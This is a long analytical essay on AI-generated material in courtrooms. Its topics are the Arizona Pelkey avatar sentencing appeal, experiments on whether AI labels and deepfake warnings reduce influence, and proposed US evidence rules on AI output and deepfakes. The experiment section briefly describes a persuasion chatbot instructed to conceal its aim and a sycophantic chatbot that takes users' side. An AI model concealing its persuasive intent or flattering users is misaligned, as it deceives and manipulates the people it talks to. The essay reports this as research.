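Finally, the judges considered whether the video had harmed Horcasitas. They admitted that the record doesn't show "precisely how the AI video factored into the sentencing calculus", but, based on what Lang had said from the bench, wrote that "there is no question it played a role". They concluded that the sentencing had been fundamentally unfair.

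The judges did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey. It may well have been the saddest part of the video, so they can't have thought it wrong in itself for a family to stir a judge's emotions. The headline of Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but it comes from Horcasitas's argument. His lawyer had complained of both emotional weight and a false "authority and authenticity", and the judges' reasons mostly concern authenticity.

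### The case for allowing the video

The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, Pelkey, and it reflected what she believed he would have said. The video was also consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read at the hearing. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) adds that the state and the family said the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from any other video at a sentencing.

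The argument from Pelkey's written statement is the strongest of these, because the statement is evidence from the man himself. If it showed that he was forgiving, Wales may have described him accurately. But a court shouldn't treat a letter that somebody else wrote in his name as coming from him, even if it matched his views perfectly. The comparison with other sentencing videos is weaker, because those typically consist of photographs and home movies, a kind of material the appeals judges allowed.

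Wales openly defends the emotional appeal. She told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, and that nobody comes out of a film complaining that it was too powerful. She had to convey her brother's 37 years of life at a two-hour hearing to a judge who had never met him. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), she says her goal was "to humanize Chris". Her defense is a good reply to anyone who thinks a sentencing should be free of feeling, and it resembles Rehnquist's point in *Payne* about faceless victims. It doesn't answer the complaint about authorship, since real recordings of Pelkey would also have shown the judge who he was.

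She also points out that no jury saw the video, which she made only after the guilty verdict, and that Lang mentioned it once in about half an hour of speaking. But according to Bot Mutiny, he refers to it several times in the excerpt in the court's opinion. Wales compares her critics to nineteenth-century courts that took years to accept photography. Courts may well grow more comfortable with AI video, but they came to accept photographs as records of what had been in front of the camera, which a synthetic likeness is not.

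### Changing who delivers the message

*False attribution* means presenting one person's words or opinions as another's. It is a different problem from excessive emotional force, and imagining the family delivering the same script in another way helps to distinguish the two.

Wales says she is prepared to read the script aloud at the new hearing. Everybody would see who was speaking, so there would be no false attribution. But a grieving sister standing a few feet away might move a judge more than an avatar would, so replacing the avatar with her might not limit the emotional effect.

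If a hired actor performed the script, the judge would hear "I forgive you" from someone who was plainly not Pelkey. Even a very moving performance would preserve most of the interpretive distance. An actor who looked and sounded exactly like Pelkey would be much closer to the avatar.

Even if the avatar read a letter that Pelkey really wrote, somebody, or the software, would still have to decide where his voice breaks and whether he looks at peace, and a judge might treat those choices as signs of what he felt. AM 590 The Answer's *From AI avatars to virtual reality crime scenes* quotes Cynthia Godsoe, a law professor and former public defender, who has a similar worry that AI video of suspects could invent details that exaggerate someone's height, weight or skin colour. Pelkey also couldn't have forgiven Horcasitas for the shooting in a letter written before it, but an avatar that read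 the letter in a gentle voice while appearing to look at Horcasitas could suggest that he had. The family can avoid these problems by having a relative read the letter, as Pelkey's brother did with the written statement.

The hardest variant is a cartoon of Pelkey that speaks the script in a stranger's voice. It would attribute the same invented forgiveness to him and could also be presented as a true representation. Most people would probably find it less troubling than the avatar (though perhaps in poor taste), because no judge would respond to a cartoon as if Pelkey were in the room. But if the whole problem were attributing invented words to a dead man, the cartoon would be just as bad. The phrase about interpretive distance fits this reaction, since viewers can see from the drawing that somebody else made it up. Realism therefore matters to the complaint about attribution as well as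 the one about emotion.

The two faults can also reinforce each other. Forgiveness from the man who died has a different standing from his sister's, touching as hers is, and a judge may be moved because it seems to come from him. Kovarsky, in *The Victims' Rights Mismatch*, argues that victims' rights are easiest to justify when the victim is alive, and that after a killing, grieving relatives take over rights whose main justification no longer applies. A synthetic likeness makes a relative's statement to the court seem to come from the person with the best claim to speak.

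False attribution can lead a judge to count the same evidence twice. If a judge starts with even odds that Pelkey would have forgiven his killer, and the family's descriptions of him have a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability should rise to 80%. Treating the avatar as another witness with the same ratio would raise it to about 94%, although the avatar only repeats what the family believes. When Lang said that the forgiveness reflected "the character I heard about today", he could have been sensibly checking for consistency or counting the family's evidence twice.

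The avatar's apparent sincerity should have carried no weight, because the same software could have made Pelkey look just as sincere while demanding the maximum sentence. The avatar's expression is therefore almost no evidence of what he would have wanted.

### Other avatars in court

A New York appeals court reacted differently to an avatar in March 2025. Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to play a video of his argument. A smartly dressed young man appeared and began to address the judges. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was Dewald's lawyer, learned that he was AI-generated, and had the video turned off within seconds. She was annoyed that Dewald hadn't told the court he would be using an avatar.

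Dewald's avatar was arguably less dangerous than Pelkey's. It had nobody's likeness, it made legal arguments that Dewald stood behind, and it gave the judges no reason to grieve. But unlike Pelkey's, it came with no disclosure, and that seems to have been what angered the court. Five weeks later, nobody objected to Pelkey's avatar, which was a labelled likeness of a dead man. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that judges may be more alert to deception than to emotional influence.

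Arizona's Supreme Court uses AI avatars, named Daniel and Victoria, to announce its rulings on YouTube. Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2025) that they were "quite realistic" and that the court should display its disclaimer more prominently. Tucson Spotlight's *Arizona court criticized for AI death penalty announcement* describes how opponents of the death penalty objected when Daniel reported that the court had upheld a man's death sentence. The avatars address the public after the judges have decided, so they can't influence a ruling, though they could make courts more used to synthetic speakers.

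### Whether the video changed the sentence

Nobody knows what Lang would have done without the video. Its message of forgiveness would lead one to expect a lighter sentence, but after hearing it he imposed the maximum for manslaughter.

At least three explanations fit the sentence. The video may have made no difference, because ten and a half years was the standard term and Lang might have chosen it anyway. It may have made him more lenient, but since he gave the maximum for manslaughter, any leniency would have to be in letting the two terms run concurrently. Or it may have made him harsher by making Pelkey's death feel like a greater loss, despite the avatar's words about forgiveness. Wales's wish to humanize her brother and the family's demand for the maximum are consistent with this last explanation, but they are also consistent with Lang basing the sentence only on the speeches of the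 ten people who came before the video.

Lang's remarks don't show which of these explanations is right. They are good evidence that he liked the video and thought about it, but a judge can speak warmly of something and give it no weight. In the war-crimes experiment, judges cited precedents that had no detectable effect on their rulings. The appeals judges were entitled to treat Lang's words as proof of reliance, because courts have to apply legal tests to the record available. The claim that the video "played a role" is much less secure as a finding about cause and effect.

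The case shows that a synthetic likeness can win a trained judge's praise even when it is labelled. Lang called its script the dead man's "obvious forgiveness" in the same remarks in which he acknowledged that the family had imagined it. This is some evidence against relying on training and disclosure. An appeal undid the sentence, but not until 17 months later, and it succeeded largely because Lang had praised the video aloud. Judges who want to avoid reversal could learn from this to say less about such videos.

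Researchers could measure the avatar's effect by giving judges the same case file and the same script, delivered by either the sister or the avatar. If the judges' sentences had a standard deviation of 18 months, about 280 judges would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of six months. Wistrich and colleagues recruited more than 1,800 judges at training conferences, so a study of that size is feasible.

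The resentencing will be a poor natural experiment on the video's effect. Gault reports that the same judge will preside and that Wales expects to deliver the same message without the avatar. In early October 2026 the court had set no date, and no new sentence or further appeal appears to have been publicly reported since. If Lang imposes ten and a half years again, the video may never have mattered, or he may still remember it, or he may want to be consistent. If he imposes less, he may be responding to the video's absence, to new information about Horcasitas, or to the appeals court's rebuke.

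## Whether knowing that something is AI-made removes its influence

Judge Lang learned from the avatar's opening words that AI had made it, but nobody knows how he would have reacted without that disclosure. Experimenters can show the same material to some people with a disclosure and to others without one. Their results test the first half of premise 4, that disclosure doesn't correct the effect of AI presentations.

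A disclosure may inform people that AI made something, that its content is false, or that they should ignore it. Learning that AI wrote an argument may not change the argument's influence, because its reasons are as good or bad as before. Learning that a video is fake should make it worthless as a record of events. But the video may still influence people who remember a vivid scene after forgetting where it came from, or who have no other account of events to replace it. An instruction to ignore something may be even harder to follow, because judges often give it about evidence that is true and useful, such as a real confession that police obtained illegally.

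### AI labels on arguments and pictures

AI labels seem to have almost no effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly 95% of participants who saw the label believed it. Older participants reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

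Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't stop people from being persuaded in live conversations either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. EU law has required chatbot providers to make this kind of disclosure since August 2026. It may do little because people already know they are talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had been.

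Ignoring an AI label can be reasonable when judging an argument, because its validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, though the author matters when readers have to take facts on trust. A photograph, however, is evidence of an event only if a camera was there, and people do seem to treat pictures differently from written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that gave the AI origin and warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. The experiments don't show how much of the images' influence remained, because every participant saw a post.

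### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also had one group read the chatbot's instructions before the conversation. These included the position it would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others, and participants reported mentally arguing back more. The researchers disclosed the aim, method and concealment together, so it isn't clear which of these weakened the effect.

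The benefit might be smaller in court, where everyone already knows that a lawyer wants to win, but the instructions given to the AI could still be informative. For example, an official who learns that a company told its AI to list every fact in favour of a chemical plant, and none against it, has good reason to give less weight to the length of the list.

Making AI less persuasive can leave people with mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue truthfully against economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (16% to 40%). With no warning, 34% of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest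 version of the warning. If the economists' consensus is right, the warning made people less likely to abandon a false belief.

Warnings can also change what people think of an AI without changing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. The banner had no clear effect on how sure they were of being in the right, although the results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Educating users may not be enough either. In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, cited in the same paper, brief AI-literacy training did not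 reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

### Videos that people know are fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about known fakes. In its second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor playing the official, and others saw a deepfake that replaced the actor's face with another man's. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group, who saw the genuine version with noise covering the incriminating words, gave an average rating of −0.29.

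| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after fake confession | Guilt rating after genuine confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Relative to the control group, the specific warning removed about 63% of the fake confession's influence. That figure is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who received the specific warning and believed it, 28 still judged the official guilty at least partly because of what he said in the video.

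Some of the remaining influence may be justified, even though it looks irrational. The people who believed the warning apparently included some who thought only that the video was "maybe" fake. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 50% chance that an official took a bribe, then sees a confession that has an 80% chance of being fake. If a genuine confession would make guilt practically certain and a fake one is no evidence either way, the juror should raise the chance of guilt to about 60%. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of the fictional story they had to judge.

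Larger experiments by an overlapping team support the main finding. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 UK adults read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed higher than among people who saw no video. With both the warning and a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions, about half of the video's influence remained.

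The researchers suggest that rejecting the accusation left a gap in people's understanding of the crash, because they had no other suspect. If so, a defence lawyer might do better by offering another explanation of the crash than by only attacking the video, though the experiments didn't test this.

Damage to someone's reputation may be harder to correct than a false belief. Michael Hameleers and colleagues studied this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They recruited more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in 2021 (Petrova, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026). Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Viewers found these videos much less believable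 than genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable without repairing the politicians' reputations.

The damage had mostly faded within a week. But a jury could reach a verdict before then, and disliking a defendant can lead jurors to demand less proof.

None of these experiments compared a video people knew was fake with the same false claim in writing, so they don't show that video is especially hard to disregard. Much of the remaining influence may come from the accusation itself. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that political deepfakes were about as credible as false text or audio. But that experiment measured whether people believe fakes, and a warning might still work better on text than on video.

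### Altered memories

A label can't help someone who never saw it or has forgotten it. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed them either the same images or AI-altered versions. Some alterations added soldiers to a scene or removed signs of climate change. People who saw AI videos made from edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the unedited images again. They were also more confident in those false memories.

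This experiment is more relevant to witnesses than to jurors, because its participants had seen the original scene. A witness who watches an AI reconstruction before trial might sincerely testify to details that the software invented. Labelling the reconstruction in court would then be too late, since its details would already be in the testimony. The experiment didn't test whether an earlier label would have prevented the false memories, and it had no group that read the false details as text. According to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Gillian Murphy, who led a separate study of deepfakes and false memories, does not consider deepfakes a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with older forms of misinformation.

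In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, fake videos influenced people who knew they were fake. Participants answered straight after watching, and many still said the video was fake, so forgetting can't explain the effect. A fake's influence could grow as people forget the warning, but the Dutch and American results show no sign of this over a week.

### Instructions to jurors

In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors largely ignored a wiretapped confession if the judge excluded it as unreliable, but not if the judge excluded it because police had obtained it illegally. Jurors apparently want to reach the right verdict and are reluctant to ignore evidence that would help. This gives some hope that jurors can disregard AI reconstructions, because a judge can truthfully explain that a reconstruction doesn't record anything.

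A *limiting instruction* tells jurors to use evidence for one purpose but not another. For example, a judge may let jurors use a defendant's old conviction to decide whether he is a truthful witness, but not whether he committed this crime. Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks found in 1985 that mock jurors with this instruction still convicted more often when they knew of a previous conviction for the same offence. An instruction to use an AI animation only to understand an expert's testimony could fail in the same way, because jurors can't easily understand a scene without picturing it as what happened.

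Instructions can even backfire. In a mock-trial experiment that Dale Broeder reported in 1959, juries awarded an injured plaintiff an average of $33,000 if the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 if he did. When the judge told juries to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. The order may have drawn attention to the insurance, or jurors may have resented it. This doesn't seem to be the usual result, however. The deepfake warnings described above all reduced the fake videos' influence on judgments of guilt.

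### Doubting genuine recordings

Warnings can also help guilty people by leading viewers to discount genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning that deepfakes exist removed about 28% of a genuine video confession's influence. The warning didn't clearly make people more likely to call the video a deepfake, so they seem to have discounted it out of general doubt. Wrongly labelling the video as a deepfake removed about 36% of its influence. The researchers recommend avoiding general warnings.

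*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes the *liar's dividend*, the benefit to people who try to discredit real videos by calling them deepfakes. Viewers often can't tell by looking whether a video is real. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports that only 21.6% of people picked out the deepfake from five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

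Lawyers have already tried to exploit doubt about whether videos are real. University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) describes a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash in which Tesla's lawyers suggested that a video was a deepfake. They failed, but Sandra Ristovska, who studies video evidence, fears that jurors will give authentic footage little or no weight.

An accusation of fakery may damage a recording's credibility without changing what people conclude. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that calling a genuine political speech misinformation or disinformation made it less credible but didn't change people's policy preferences. More extreme accusations were less believable. These findings may not apply to trials, because a criminal conviction can depend on a single recording in a way that policy preferences often don't.

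Some extra doubt about recordings is reasonable. If a recording of a threat is 90 times as likely to exist when the defendant made the threat as when he didn't, it is very strong evidence. If convincing fakes become ten times as common, the ratio falls to about 9, and jurors should trust the recording less. But they should also consider evidence about the particular recording, which a general warning doesn't provide, such as whether an independent witness heard the threat.

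### What might help judges and jurors

Disclosing an AI's purpose and instructions to online volunteers removed about half of its influence on them. A specific warning removed nearly two thirds of a fake video's influence in Clark and Lewandowsky's small second experiment, but apparently less than half in a much larger one by Spearing and colleagues. Labels that disclosed only AI authorship had almost no effect on how persuasive arguments were, but modestly reduced belief in misleading pictures. None of these experiments tested judges or real juries. Judges have more practice at disregarding information, but they might not do much better, since they have trouble ignoring settlement demands and privileged conversations.

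The most common disclosures also don't suit acknowledged AI evidence, because everyone already knows that AI made it and it usually isn't simply false. An animation of a crash may show the right cars on the right road, but at a speed that one side's expert chose. A more useful disclosure would be "No witness gave a speed, and the defence's expert assumed 60 miles per hour." For a synthetic likeness, a more useful disclosure would name the person who wrote the words, although the Arizona appeals court doubted that any disclaimer would be enough.

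Researchers should test whether such specific disclosures reduce errors without making people ignore accurate information. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,500 people, who retained 17% less information from a public health message when told at the start that AI had made it. If disclosure affected jurors the same way, they would learn less from an accurate animation. But when the AI's role was concealed, people who found out afterwards trusted the source much less.

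## Courtroom rules on illustrative aids and AI-generated evidence

Labels and warnings leave people to correct their own judgment, but the rules of evidence can keep material from a jury altogether. The other side can also cross-examine and appeal. The second half of premise 4 concerns whether these protections work. No experiment seems to have measured how well they work on AI material, so the evidence is mainly the rules themselves, a few rulings, and the records of a committee that has spent more than three years deciding whether to change the rules.

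Suppose a truck and a car collide at a junction, and the car's driver sues the trucking company. Her lawyer gives an AI system the police measurements, photographs and a statement from a witness who said the truck was going "fast". The system produces a video in which the truck runs a red light at 55 miles per hour while its driver looks down at a phone, although no witness mentioned a phone. In a US federal court, the lawyer can offer this video either to help jurors follow other evidence or as evidence itself.

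### The reconstruction as an illustrative aid

An *illustrative aid* helps the jury, or a judge sitting alone, understand evidence or argument, but it isn't evidence. Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed these aids since December 2024. A judge may allow one unless dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its usefulness for understanding.

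If an engineer testifies that the truck was going about 55, the video could help jurors picture that speed at that junction. The phone in the video doesn't help them understand the engineer's testimony, and the judge could make the lawyer remove it if somebody notices it. Rule 107 also covers aids to argument, so the lawyer could ask to show the video in a closing speech, when no witness is left to question about it.

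Jurors can't take an illustrative aid into the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. This stops them from replaying a video while they deliberate, but they will already have seen it in court. The research on animation and memory suggests they may still remember it weeks later.

The rule also requires parties to enter an aid into the record when practicable. Without the aid in the record, an appeals court deciding whether a video was unfair might have only a transcript of people discussing it.

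### The reconstruction as proof

The lawyer may instead offer the video as *demonstrative evidence*, which can prove a fact and which the jury may normally consult while deliberating. The video must then meet more requirements, including Rule 901, which calls for only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what its proponent says it is. If the lawyer says only that the video is a reconstruction made by a certain system from certain data, testimony from the person who ran the system would probably be enough.

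Rule 702, on expert testimony, is much harder to satisfy. The proponent must show that, more likely than not, the expert's opinion will help the trier of fact, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. A conventional crash simulation calculates speed from skid marks, vehicle weights and road friction, and engineers can check it against test crashes. A generative video model produces plausible-looking footage from a description. It may not calculate anything about the actual truck, and the truck in the video may be going fast only because the lawyer typed "speeding". Such a video should fail Rule 702 if it is offered as proof of the truck's speed.

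The difference between the rules gives a lawyer with a realistic but unreliable video an incentive to offer it as an illustration of an engineer's testimony. The engineer's method must be reliable, but the software that made the video doesn't have to meet the same test. That is reasonable for a simple diagram, where every line comes from the testimony, but less reasonable for generative video, which adds many details that nobody described.

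### How much prejudice Rule 403 allows

Even if the video meets these requirements, the judge can exclude it under Rule 403 when the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its probative value. The word "substantially" favours admission, so the jury should still see a video that the judge thinks will do slightly more harm than good. The rule allows some undue influence by design, partly because excluding relevant evidence also causes mistakes, and partly because the other side can attack weak evidence in front of the jury.

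Rulemakers have reversed this balance where they expect jurors to misuse evidence. When a criminal defendant testifies, prosecutors may use some of his past convictions to attack his truthfulness, but only if their value for that purpose outweighs their prejudicial effect. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records a 7 to 2 vote to require that the value substantially outweigh the prejudice. Rulemakers could easily write a similar test for realistic AI reconstructions. Pennsylvania's version of Rule 403 takes a middle position by omitting the word "substantially".

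The leading case on unfair prejudice is *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Old Chief was on trial for, among other things, possessing a gun after a serious criminal conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, but prosecutors insisted on telling the jury that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the trial judge should have made the prosecutors accept the admission. Justice David Souter wrote that evidence is unfairly prejudicial to a defendant if it can lead jurors to convict "on a ground different from proof specific to the offense charged". Jurors who knew about the assault might have convicted Old Chief because they thought he was violent.

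By this definition, evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts one side. Jurors may properly blame the company because an accurate video shows how fast the truck was going. They would be deciding on an improper basis if they blamed the company because the software put a frightened child in the back of the car.

Souter also said that a judge should give an item less credit if other evidence would prove the same point with less risk. This is very close to a matched-content comparison. The judge in the truck case could compare the video with an overhead diagram showing the same speeds and positions, and credit the video only with what it adds.

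But another part of the opinion favours vivid evidence. Souter wrote that prosecutors may normally choose how to prove their case, because a concrete story has a legitimate force that a bare admission lacks. Old Chief won because the name of his earlier crime added nothing to the story of the new one. A crash reconstruction shows the events the jury has to judge, so a lawyer who wants to use one has a much better argument than the prosecutors in *Old Chief* had.

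### From computer animation to generative AI

In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction of Michael Serge, a former police officer who had shot his wife and said that she had attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors had shown the jury a computer animation illustrating their experts' account of the shooting. The court distinguished an animation, which illustrates an opinion that a witness has already reached, from a simulation, in which a computer generates the conclusion. The party offering a simulation must show that its method is sound. The court approved of the fact that the animated figures had no voices, facial expressions or lifelike movements. The trial judge had also warned jurors that the animation was only as good as the testimony behind it.

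Generative video makes both parts of this reasoning harder to apply. The truck video looks like an illustration of the engineer's opinion, but the direction of the driver's gaze came from the software, not the engineer. Current systems can also add voices, faces and lifelike movement at almost no cost. A judge could still insist on silent grey figures, and *Serge* provides a good argument for doing so.

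Serge complained that he couldn't afford his own animation, while the prosecution's had cost between $10,000 and $20,000. AI now lets poor defendants answer the prosecution's reconstruction with their own, which is fairer. But jurors who see two invented versions of a shooting may be no closer to knowing what happened.

*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) was one of the first American rulings on AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka, charged with murdering three people outside a bar near Seattle, said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show phone footage that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the software had generated the added pixels by prediction. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts didn't generally accept the method and because the video could confuse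 the jury. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) adds a concern that the enhanced version would capture the jury's attention.

This looks like a good application of the rules, because the original footage was still available and contained everything the camera had recorded. But it is only one trial court's ruling and doesn't bind other judges. Quinn Emanuel warns that courts without a uniform standard will improvise and may reach inconsistent results.

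In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), two people suing without a lawyer over a housing dispute in California submitted a video of a supposed witness. The judge noticed a flat voice, a blurry face and repeated expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the case. Detection depended on the judge's alertness and the poor quality of the fake.

### The proposed rule on AI output

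Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what applies when a non-expert reports an AI system's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony. In the crash case, the truck driver might testify that an AI system's output indicated the car was speeding.

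The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to cover "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. If the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the evidence would have to meet the standards of Rule 702. The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025 and drew more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's agenda book (2026).

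Supporters thought the problem was already serious. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee's example was facial recognition, where the only witness may be someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. If Rule 702 didn't apply, a party could avoid scrutiny by not calling an expert.

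Some opponents thought the rule was unnecessary. In testimony for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). These objections have some force, but reported cases are a poor measure of what happens in ordinary trials, because judges often rule on evidence without publishing an opinion.

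Others thought the rule would make matters worse. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule's text would let in more unreliable testimony, because setting conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert may suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. Unlike software, an expert can explain a method's weaknesses under cross-examination.

The committee's redraft of May 2026 addresses some of this criticism. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and allows other proof, such as good validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances. An explanatory note says judges should consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This instruction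 is meant to counter automation bias, though nobody has shown that it works on jurors.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to seek public comment on the new version until it had consulted technology experts. Its report for the early June meeting of its parent body, the Standing Committee, included the AI rules for information only, not for approval.

Bellin would instead extend the law on *hearsay* to statements by AI. Under that law, a witness generally can't repeat what another person said out of court to prove that it was true, but there are many exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable. Furman's report expresses doubt that the existing hearsay rule applies, because the rule's remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI process. Bellin could reply that many hearsay exceptions already admit statements by people who never testify.

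Neither reform would do much about vividness. Rule 707 concerns whether AI output is reliable, and a reliable reconstruction may still horrify people more than the issue warrants. The rule also wouldn't apply to the truck video if the lawyer used it as an illustrative aid, because an illustrative aid isn't evidence.

### The deepfake draft

The committee has kept a separate draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

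Existing law deals with unsupported claims that evidence is a deepfake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

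The draft would probably lead to the same result, because the defendant would fail at the first step. If he had found something suspicious, such as inconsistent timestamps, the prosecution would have had a harder task than under the current rules. The draft's note says that testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily meet the higher standard, since a good fake can fool people who know the scene.

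The note also addresses lawyers who tell jurors that no video can be trusted. Judges can already exclude such general claims under Rule 403, and in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked. Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that a general warning weakened the effect of a genuine confession supports excluding such claims.

An earlier proposal by Maura Grossman and the retired judge Paul Grimm would have gone further than the committee's draft, which covers only authenticity. If a challenger showed that an item was probably fabricated or altered, the judge could admit it only if its probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect. Judges would therefore have directly considered the danger of a convincing fake.

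The committee is waiting partly because few federal judges have encountered the problem. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a survey in early 2026, 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded (under 2%) had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The survey had a 45% response rate, couldn't count fakes that nobody challenged, and left out state courts, which hear most family disputes.

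In the survey, one judge described a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Nobody has established that generative AI made the material, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to criminal charges without a court ruling on its authenticity.

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026 and heard from a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell media made by recent models from real media. If they are right, judges can't count on spotting future fakes as easily as the one in *Mendones*.

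Courts would then have to rely on a file's history. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata, a missing original file or gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa points out that at most two of them concern what a person can see or hear. A party who can't pay a forensic analyst might therefore be unable to challenge a deepfake.

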